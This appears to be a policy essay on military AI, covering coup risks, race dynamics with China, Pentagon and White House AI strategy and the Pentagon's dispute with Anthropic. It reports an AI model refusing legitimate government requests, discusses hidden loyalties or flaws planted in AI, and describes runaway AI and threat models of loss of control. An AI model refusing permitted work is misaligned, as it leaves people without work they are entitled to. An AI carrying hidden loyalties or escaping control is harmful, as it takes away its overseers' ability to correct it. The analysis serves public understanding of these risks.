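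Davidson and colleagues still want to train military AI to follow the law and sometimes to refuse a leader who insists an order is legal. They admit this is difficult. The South Korean soldiers could see that the people in front of them were unarmed, but a commander might give a robot false reports that armed terrorists had taken the building. A leader with a capable AI adviser could also search for a legal loophole that the robots would accept but a human officer would dismiss as absurd.

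Human lawyers also disagree about where the line is. Another Lawfare article accepts that officers should refuse to launch a coup or shoot peaceful protesters, but objects to letting officers veto otherwise lawful orders, such as supporting border security, because they fear political misuse. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion that follows when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful order to use force at home. Soldiers can work through that confusion when it arises, but engineers would have to settle much of it in advance, and whoever approved the AI's instructions would be deciding how far the army should obey the president.

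Another option is to keep the duty with people and involve enough of them. Admiral Cooper of Central Command has said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newsday (2026). That policy keeps someone in place who can refuse, but it sets no minimum number of people. If one loyal officer can approve the actions of 1,000 drones, a plotter has to persuade only that officer.

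Davidson and colleagues therefore propose that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to block them. The choice of officials matters as much as their number. If three approvers each had a 10 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, all three would approve it 73 percent of the time. If they did not owe their jobs to the president and each had a 50 percent chance of refusing, that would fall to about 13 percent.

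Requiring joint approval slows decisions. There is no time to wait for a judge while a missile is approaching, so a sensible version would probably require joint approval for operations at home and exempt air defence. A president who wanted to avoid the judge would then try to describe a domestic operation as defence. That would still be better than a system in which the president didn't have to persuade anyone.

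### A ministry with one supplier

The other hard case, which involves no robots or coup, is a defence ministry that can't plan its operations, manage its supplies or read its intelligence without one company's model. The company could withdraw the model, raise its price or ask for a favourable law, and the minister would have to weigh each demand against the risk that the armed forces could no longer operate.

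Something like the early stages of this already exists. Newsday reports that until early 2026, Anthropic was the only leading AI developer whose model the Pentagon had approved for classified networks. After Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use, the government moved to cut the company off. In response, 22 former senior military officials told a court that the "sudden uncertainty" could disrupt planning and endanger soldiers in ongoing operations. They were criticising the government, but if an abrupt end to the contract would endanger soldiers, it would do so whichever side ended it.

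The disruption they warn about would fall short of helplessness. The military said it would shift the work to Google, OpenAI and xAI, and a supplier that can be replaced in a few months can inconvenience a ministry but not control it. If the supplier's model were a superintelligence, the next best model might be unable to do the job at all. Practitioners in the 2026 survey also complained that their own government can't test models for itself, and a ministry in that position couldn't judge a replacement either.

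As a remedy, Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several companies, but warn that this may protect less than it seems to. If four contractors all designed their weapons with the same laboratory's AI, a secret loyalty or hidden flaw in that AI could affect all four. A ministry would have to ask which AI its suppliers had used, and perhaps which AI those companies' own suppliers had used.

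Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to get what it wants. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance can be an obstacle if it is the only supplier, but a government with four suppliers needs only one to agree. This puts Davidson and colleagues' recommendations somewhat in tension, because they also want contracts to restrict what governments may do with AI, on the grounds that a government can't change a contract alone. With many suppliers, those restrictions would work only if every supplier insisted on the same terms or a legislature imposed them by law. Legislation seems better, because voters can remove legislators but have no say over a company's terms of service.

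### What officials have said

Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, has come closest among serving intelligence chiefs to discussing who would command a superintelligence. She previously ran the technology branch of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, as "Q". Her first major speech, on 15 December 2025, was mostly about Russia and the work of her officers, but she also said that control over advanced technologies was "shifting from states to corporations, and sometimes to individuals", and that some algorithms were becoming as powerful as states (Metreweli (2025), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*).

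Her remark supports the claim that companies are gaining power over governments, though she did not mention superintelligence or coups. She called power "more diffuse", but it can be concentrated at the same time. If a capability that only two governments once had passes to five companies, more organisations hold it than before, but they may be led by a handful of people whom nobody elected. She did not discuss whether a government might turn AI on its own citizens, which the head of a government agency would be unlikely to raise.

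Retired American officers have spoken more directly about power at home, though usually about troops rather than AI. In June 2025, retired four-star officers and former Army and Navy secretaries backed California's lawsuit against the deployment of forces in Los Angeles, warning of grave risks to service members and civilians, according to the Office of Governor Newsom's *Military Leaders to Trump* (2025). The 72 signatories of the Protect Democracy brief defended Mark Kelly, a senator and retired Navy captain whom the Pentagon tried to punish after he spoke publicly about illegal orders. They said many fellow veterans were keeping quiet for fear of reprisal. If they are right, the duty to refuse illegal orders is already under some strain, even with human soldiers.

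The most common demand about AI itself is for limits on surveillance. More than two dozen former officials, academics and technology experts asked Congress for clear rules on AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*. They based their case against mass surveillance on the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. Shanahan also opposed it, saying "Mass surveillance of US citizens? No thanks", as quoted in Briefly's *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat*.

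Elissa Slotkin, a senator and former CIA analyst, connects the two subjects. She organised the video in which she, Kelly and four other lawmakers told soldiers that they need not follow illegal orders. She also wrote a bill that would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) gives human accountability as a reason to restrict autonomous lethal weapons as well.

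Some people signed more than one of these statements, so fewer people are behind them than it may seem. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, signed the letter to Congress, the brief supporting Kelly and the court filing by the 22 former officials. Thad Allen, a retired Coast Guard admiral, signed the brief and the court filing.

The officials' reasons also differ from the researchers'. In comments that Marcus reprints in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, Shanahan opposes putting any large language model "in its current form" in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Better engineering could eventually meet that objection, but it would also increase the danger of a coup, because a plotter needs machines that work. An official who wants weapons to be reliable before anyone deploys them may therefore have no objection to a perfectly reliable army controlled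 by one person.

### Objections

Critics can reply that no one keeps a lead in AI for long, and Davidson and colleagues supply some of the evidence themselves. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, so a group with a ninth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in two years. Four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Thieves may also copy models. If many organisations soon have the same capabilities, they can keep each other in check.

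The researchers answer that a short lead may be enough. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and would probably never release the best hacking or weapons-design systems. If four months brought three years' progress, a rival four months behind would be badly outmatched. But without such rapid progress, the spread of AI is a good reason to doubt that a company could overpower a state. It is much less reassuring about a president whose soldiers have been replaced by obedient robots, because he doesn't need better AI than other countries, only command of the machines his own country has bought.

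Physical production is another obstacle. A superintelligence might design an excellent weapon in an afternoon, but somebody still has to mine the metal, build the factory and test the result. Armies take years to build and are hard to hide. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could eventually run factories without human workers who might reveal the plan, and that a company with a large civilian robot industry could convert it to military use. They also seem right to consider a chief executive directly building a secret army riskier and less plausible than other routes.

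A plotter might not need to build anything, because he could hack robots that the army already owns. The cases of Ghana and Dahomey suggest that he wouldn't need all of them. Hacking many different systems at once would be very hard, unless the same AI had designed most of them and left the same weaknesses in each. So slow production protects a country best against outsiders who start with no weapons, and gives little protection against a head of state who already has an army.

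Nuclear deterrence is the best objection to the idea that one state could dominate all the others. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an enemy's superintelligence can find or disable 98 percent of them. The remaining four could destroy four cities, and few leaders would attack at that risk. Davidson and colleagues suggest in a footnote that superintelligence could produce technologies that alter the balance of power at least as much as nuclear weapons did. One example might be the cyberattack Mitre describes, which leaves the enemy unable to strike back. It would disable the command system, so the attacker would not have to find every submarine. But the attacker would have to be nearly certain that it had worked, and could not rehearse it on the real target.

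Nuclear deterrence still has gaps. A government is unlikely to use nuclear weapons over a rival taking over its export markets or reading its secret cables, so a state with superintelligence could gain a great deal without provoking a nuclear response. A nuclear power that feared losing its deterrent might also strike before the rival's system was ready. And nuclear weapons do not protect citizens from their own government. Nobody can use them against a coup in their own capital, and the people who carried out the coup would then control the arsenal.

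## The case for moving fast, and the replies to it

The Trump administration rejects a halt because it expects China to carry on. If China built superintelligence first, it might gain a decisive advantage, and the United States would have given up its own chance of one. On this view, delay is risky because someone else could build the system while a government waits for proof that it can be controlled.

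### Why a halt could make things worse

A government can stop its own laboratories but not its rivals', so a halt in one country removes only the risk that country would have added. If a less careful government then builds the first superintelligence, the world could still lose control of it, and the country that stopped would have no say in its use. That country may also lack the models it needs to study the dangers or defend its networks. So someone who thinks loss of control is quite likely can still favour speed, as long as they expect their own side to be more careful than its rivals.

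But making a system safe takes time. If the United States were twelve months ahead, it could spend six months testing a dangerous system and still finish first, and its lead would have made everyone safer. If it skipped the testing for fear of losing its lead, coming first would not make its system any safer. Officials who defend speed on safety grounds therefore need to say when the leader should slow down.

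Rivals' weapons are another reason to move fast, and this one doesn't depend on superintelligence. Barrett (2026) reports in *'It's not science fiction'* that experts want the US military to work out how to fight fast and reckless enemy AI agents that may not operate under the same oversight. An air base under attack from such agents can't wait for a treaty, but an equally reckless agent of its own may not be a good defence.

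### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. In the strategy from the Department of War (2026), he tells senior leaders that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He writes that they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

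Hegseth doesn't define alignment. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes him to mean the alignment of AI systems, which is the natural reading. If he meant that, he was telling commanders to accept some risk that their AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. But the sentence appears in a paragraph about adoption rates, and an officer could also read it as a complaint about offices that can't agree with each other. The article also reports that the Navy's own strategy adopts the same trade-off.

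He orders that new commercial models be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of the strategy's seven flagship projects is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

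The public text contains nothing about superintelligence. Hegseth is arguing about how quickly the armed forces should adopt models that companies have already released, and the statement Mullen signed would still allow them to do that. But in practice the two positions would be hard to combine, because if a company released a superintelligence, the 30-day rule would give it to the military before anyone had much time to study it.

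Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth treats the race as a settled fact. Singh argues that nobody outside the AI laboratories can measure who is winning, and that the people who supply the numbers profit from them. The public strategy contains no evidence of what rivals are doing, though a classified annex may. There may also be no single race to measure. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that China's military is investing selectively in AI, and that one analyst based in Taiwan thinks it may already have overtaken the United States in drone swarms.

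Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon will measure success by how fast it adopts new technology, not by reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact". But he doesn't ask for a measure of how often systems fail, and a programme manager who has to report deployment speed every month has a reason to test less.

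The Pentagon also has fewer people to do the testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut roughly half the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, War on the Rocks reports, and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. This weakens Hegseth's argument more than any doubt about China does, because a department can sensibly accept a risk in exchange for speed only if it has some idea how large the risk is.

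### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which replaced Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI. In it, he promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and tells agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". He justifies the hurry by claiming that competitors already use military AI with little regard for human oversight.

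Trump pays more attention to control than Hegseth did in January. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defines a system as steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they set, which is close to what specialists call alignment. A system is controllable if people can monitor and correct it. Trump also tells agencies to prioritise research on both. The defence secretary has 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons, and defence and intelligence officials have 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

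Taken literally, these definitions would stop an agency from adopting a superintelligence that nobody could correct. But they require only that a system be "designed to be" controllable, which is a weaker standard than showing that it is, and the memorandum doesn't limit what companies may build. Trump also wants to prevent suppliers from disabling or materially modifying systems the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect soldiers from a company withdrawing its product during a war, but a company that found a dangerous flaw would also need permission to fix it.

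Readers disagree about the policy's direction. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the memorandum and in an executive order on AI security that Trump signed three days earlier. The Electronic Privacy Information Center takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing Trump of paying "lip service" to rights and privacy. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Klare is right that the administration now asks for controllable systems, but the memorandum doesn't settle what happens if establishing that a system is controllable would cause delay.

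The race with China had already shaped the executive order. Military Times' *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making* (2026) reports that in May Trump postponed signing an order that would have required government review of AI models, because he feared falling behind competitors such as China. The order he signed on 2 June set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models.

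### Meink and the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and the heads of some other companies agreed. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, then argued that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably among the most important things the United States had to do, for military and economic reasons. He considers it a race the country must not lose, according to a summary of a Politico report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava.

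Meink uses similar language with his own staff. In his foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, he writes that "we must accelerate" and expects every leader to dismantle barriers. ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design* reports that his plans for 2032 include at least 500 uncrewed fighters to fly alongside piloted ones, another 500 cheaper uncrewed aircraft, and thousands of autonomous one-way attack weapons for special forces. None of this obviously needs a superintelligence, so a pause limited to superintelligence might change very little of what he plans to buy.

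Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, replied most directly to the calls for a slowdown. On 23 September, hours before Xi Jinping was due in the United States, he said that every technology carries risks but "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. His argument works against a pause in one country, but not against the joint pause that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Trump and Xi to negotiate. Sanders also introduced a bill to pause advanced AI the same day Stanley spoke.

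Stanley also said that American companies are ahead and will stay ahead. If he is sure of that, the country has time for some delay. He could reply that the lead exists only because nobody has slowed down, but then the lead is less secure than he made it sound.

Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the Pentagon is as exposed as any other organisation to a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages systems. Népszava reports that he thinks the department is very capable of assessing such risks but has so far avoided the responsibility. Trump sides with the Pentagon and considers the fears unfounded because he expects people to keep control of advanced AI.

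### Letting machines decide

Some defence thinkers want military AI to have the authority to make decisions, not just advise on them. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College argued for this in 2024. A common argument is that AI can decide faster. If one side's drones choose their targets in two seconds and the other side waits thirty for an officer's approval, the first side can act fifteen times before the second acts once. A commander who insists on approval for moral reasons may lose his force as a result.

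Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under Biden, bases his case on accuracy instead. At a round table in July 2026 he said that once AI does "a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", commanders should "let the AI do it", according to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026). AI doesn't get tired or afraid, and he thinks many Americans would rather be pulled over by a robot than by a police officer, because engineers can program a robot not to shoot. He has also flown in an AI-controlled F-16 and judged the AI at least as good as the best pilots at the manoeuvres he saw.

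Kendall's condition is that "you got to be confident of that". He wants the Air Force to verify that each tool does exactly what its designers intended, and thinks the machine has to beat a human on the human's best day. So his position depends on the testing capacity that the Pentagon has been cutting. His condition is also much easier to meet in a dogfight or on a firing range, where testers can run the same situation thousands of times, than in a decision about whether to start a war.

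Vice President JD Vance took the other side in May, when he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. His objection is moral, so making the machines more accurate wouldn't address it. Vance, a Republican, wants a firmer human role than the Air Force secretary in the previous administration, a Democratic one, so the disagreement doesn't follow party lines.

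### A race between two countries

An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument over speed. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. A country scores 10 if it races alone, 6 if both hold back, 0 if both race, and −10 if only the other races. Each country that races adds r to the chance of a catastrophe, which would lower both countries' scores by 100.

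The table shows the first country's results. It leaves out any risk the rival adds, because the first country bears that risk whatever it does.

| First country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 6 | −10 |
| Races | 10 − 100r | 0 − 100r |

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice when r is below 4 percent (10 − 100r > 6). If the rival races, racing is the better choice when r is below 10 percent (−100r > −10).

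So when r is below 4 percent, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, as Meink would advise. But if both follow this advice when r is 3 percent, they create a 6 percent chance of catastrophe and each ends up at −6, whereas each would have got 6 if both had held back.

If racing adds more than 10 percent to the chance of a catastrophe, a country should hold back even if its rival races, because the added risk is worse than falling behind. Browne seems to believe that the world is in this position. If he is right, restraint is worthwhile even without a treaty, but governments have to believe the estimate.

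When r is between 4 and 10 percent, a country should do whatever its rival does, so its choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. With r at 7 percent, holding back is the better choice if that chance is above 50 percent. At 5 percent the country would need to be 83 percent sure its rival would hold back, and at 9 percent only 17 percent sure. Two officials who agree exactly about the danger can therefore still give opposite advice because one trusts Beijing more than the other does.

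Verification can help with that. Suppose inspectors could catch a cheat so early that a country racing alone gained only 4 instead of 10, and its rival lost only 4. If r was above 4 percent, restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Below that, it would still be the better choice as long as the rival held back, because 4 is less than 6. Officials who think r is small therefore have the most reason to care about inspections, but they rarely ask for them.

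The thresholds also depend heavily on what people mean by a catastrophe. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, they fall to 0.4 and 1 percent. Nobody knows r, the amount one country adds to the chance of a catastrophe by racing. The practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology estimated the total chance of an AI catastrophe, not this added risk. A country could also lower its own r by racing more carefully.

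Real governments also choose repeatedly, so they can slow down in small steps and watch how the other responds, which makes cooperation easier than it is here. But cooperation is also harder because more than two governments are involved and private companies do most of the building. A lead may also be worth less than 10 if rivals can copy the leader's technology. In his memorandum, Trump tells agencies to help companies resist "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. If such attacks work, American racing partly helps China advance too.

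### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a way for rivals to restrain each other without relying on trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

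Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could use it to dominate them, or could lose control of it and get them killed along with itself. They would therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeded, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they have the means. They could spy on the project, corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A government that expects this has less reason to try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

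In the race example, suppose successful sabotage reduces the payoff from trying to win alone to 0. If sabotage succeeds more than 40 percent of the time, trying to win alone is worth less than 6 on average, so joint restraint is better even if r is zero. The threat of sabotage can therefore change the choice without being very reliable, though this calculation leaves out the war that the sabotage might start.

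A threat of sabotage works only if the government making it can detect what it is supposed to stop, and spies would find it even harder than treaty inspectors to recognise a dangerous training run. The decisive step could be a new method that a few researchers keep on their own computers. A government that relies on sabotage would have to strike on suspicion, and could easily strike too early or too late.

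It isn't clear that sabotage would achieve enough either. Corrupting a training run might delay the rival by a few weeks, and the rival could restart from a backup stored elsewhere. The threat of sabotage also encourages governments to bury, disperse and hide their data centres, which makes verification harder. Nuclear deterrence threatens to destroy the attacker's cities after an attack, so it doesn't depend on finding a hidden project in time.

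The greatest danger is escalation. Suppose China damaged an American data centre because it wrongly believed that a breakthrough was weeks away. An American president would see an unprovoked attack on the country's most valuable industry. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments agree on which kinds of sabotage are less escalatory, and build data centres away from cities. These measures would save lives, but the first requires rivals to discuss in advance how they would attack each other. Governments that can do that might also be able to negotiate limits on AI training itself.

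### What Chinese officials and military writers say

Chinese leaders have repeatedly endorsed human control of AI. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

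In July 2025, an article in the PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately in war and called for research into the ethics and law of using them. The concern was malfunction rather than a superintelligence escaping its makers. The Chinese military belongs to the Communist Party, and its writers can't easily publish views the Party opposes, so the article is better evidence of what the Party allows people to discuss than of what officers privately think.

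The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to fear losing control. It insists on the army's absolute loyalty, and a weapon that might fail to follow its orders would threaten the Party as well as the enemy. But China might still refuse to slow down. American leaders promise human control while trying to go faster, and Chinese leaders seem equally comfortable doing both.

Each side also looks for signs of bad faith in the other's documents. In his memorandum, Trump accuses competitors of neglecting human oversight. Fudan University (2026), a civilian institution in Shanghai, analysed the memorandum and concluded that his administration has not abandoned its "innovation-first, low-regulation orientation". If officials in Beijing agree, the memorandum's passages about controllable systems will do little to convince them that America is holding back.

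### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on 25 September, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly the same apart from the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House wanted the next exchange by November.

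The channel could be useful in a crisis like the attack on Hugging Face, when it took a week to establish whose agents were responsible. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. A hotline would at least let it try. But Stephen Wu, an investor, notes that much depends on what counts as an "incident" and who answers at each end. American officials also couldn't use the hotline to explain an accident that the company responsible hadn't noticed yet.

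Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's account of Xi's words, as Rediff quotes it, is more general. Because the limit on autonomy covers only "major" actions, the agreement might still allow Meink's one-way attack weapons or a Chinese drone swarm, unless the two governments say otherwise.

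Before the meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could lower r for both countries without requiring trust, because a good test is useful to a government even if its rival cheats. But the exchange wouldn't reveal whether either country was secretly racing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also suggests that Trump feels free to talk because he is confident that America is ahead. If so, a lead can make cooperation easier, which is a better argument for speed than most of the Pentagon's.

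### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At home, the administration has relied mainly on the companies to police themselves. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology firms signed a White House accord under which the firms are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that decided an audit was slowing it down too much could legally ignore the audit.

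On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force deals with AI in general, despite its name, and is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure. An intelligence chief is well placed to judge what China is building, but is also likely to see AI mainly as a contest with foreign powers.

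Clayton still chaired the Force in late November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. By then the Justice Department had set up its own task force, which is the department's main contact with Clayton's. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the memorandum that founded the department's task force, which concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The task force is also to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Prosecuting someone who steals a model or uses one to commit fraud does little about a model that its own developer can't control.

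## Who sets the limits on military AI: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because the company would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. A former defence secretary, several former service secretaries and other retired security officials supported the company in court. Two federal courts have since ruled in opposite ways under different laws, and the dispute was still unresolved in late November.

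### The contract and the two refusals

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed history in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The order also records that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and that in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

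Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop prohibited uses.

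In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, required a similar clause in every AI contract, as part of the strategy that ranked speed above perfect alignment.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each refusal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day, and said the department had not taken up his offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

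Amodei objected to mass surveillance on civil liberties grounds. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. One record reveals little, but AI could combine millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thinks that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

A more capable model might be safer in a weapon, which would weaken his first objection, but it would also be better at monitoring a whole population, which would strengthen his second.

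### The breakdown in February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had plenty of other suppliers who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

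Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated his company as a danger and the other its product as essential. A country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, as much of Europe did on Russian gas, so the threats don't strictly contradict each other. But a government that really feared sabotage would be unlikely to force a company it suspected to supply more.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that needed time to replace it six months. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

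The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, emailed Amodei that they were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it, according to news reports. Lin could not reconcile these dealings with a genuine belief that the company might poison its own software.

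### The evidence that Anthropic was a risk

The government based the designation on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The company replied that it can't access a model once the department has installed it, and that an installed model does not change by itself. To alter Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence against this and later dropped the claim.

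The Pentagon could still argue that Anthropic might train the next model to refuse military work. This concern had some basis. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had turned down government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic later fixed those problems, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Testing would catch many such refusals, but it can't cover every request that might come up in a war.

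Any supplier's model might do this, which is a problem for the government. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, and told Lin that the difference with Anthropic was a lack of trust.

Michael's best evidence of a veto was a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to his later declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in approving operations. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic may have meant the exceptions as a concession, but they would have been worse for commanders in one respect. Commanders can plan around a fixed ban, but an exception granted by telephone would make an operation depend on a company executive's decision while it was under way.

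Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to another supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

### Two courts and two laws

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged it in two courts on the same day, 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
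|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate it |
| First ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | For the department, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September |

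In California, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also ruled that the company did not fit the law's definition of a risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

The appeals court gave much more weight to the war with Iran. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation, setting "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might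 be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the department in September. Katsas wrote that it had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. Both judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

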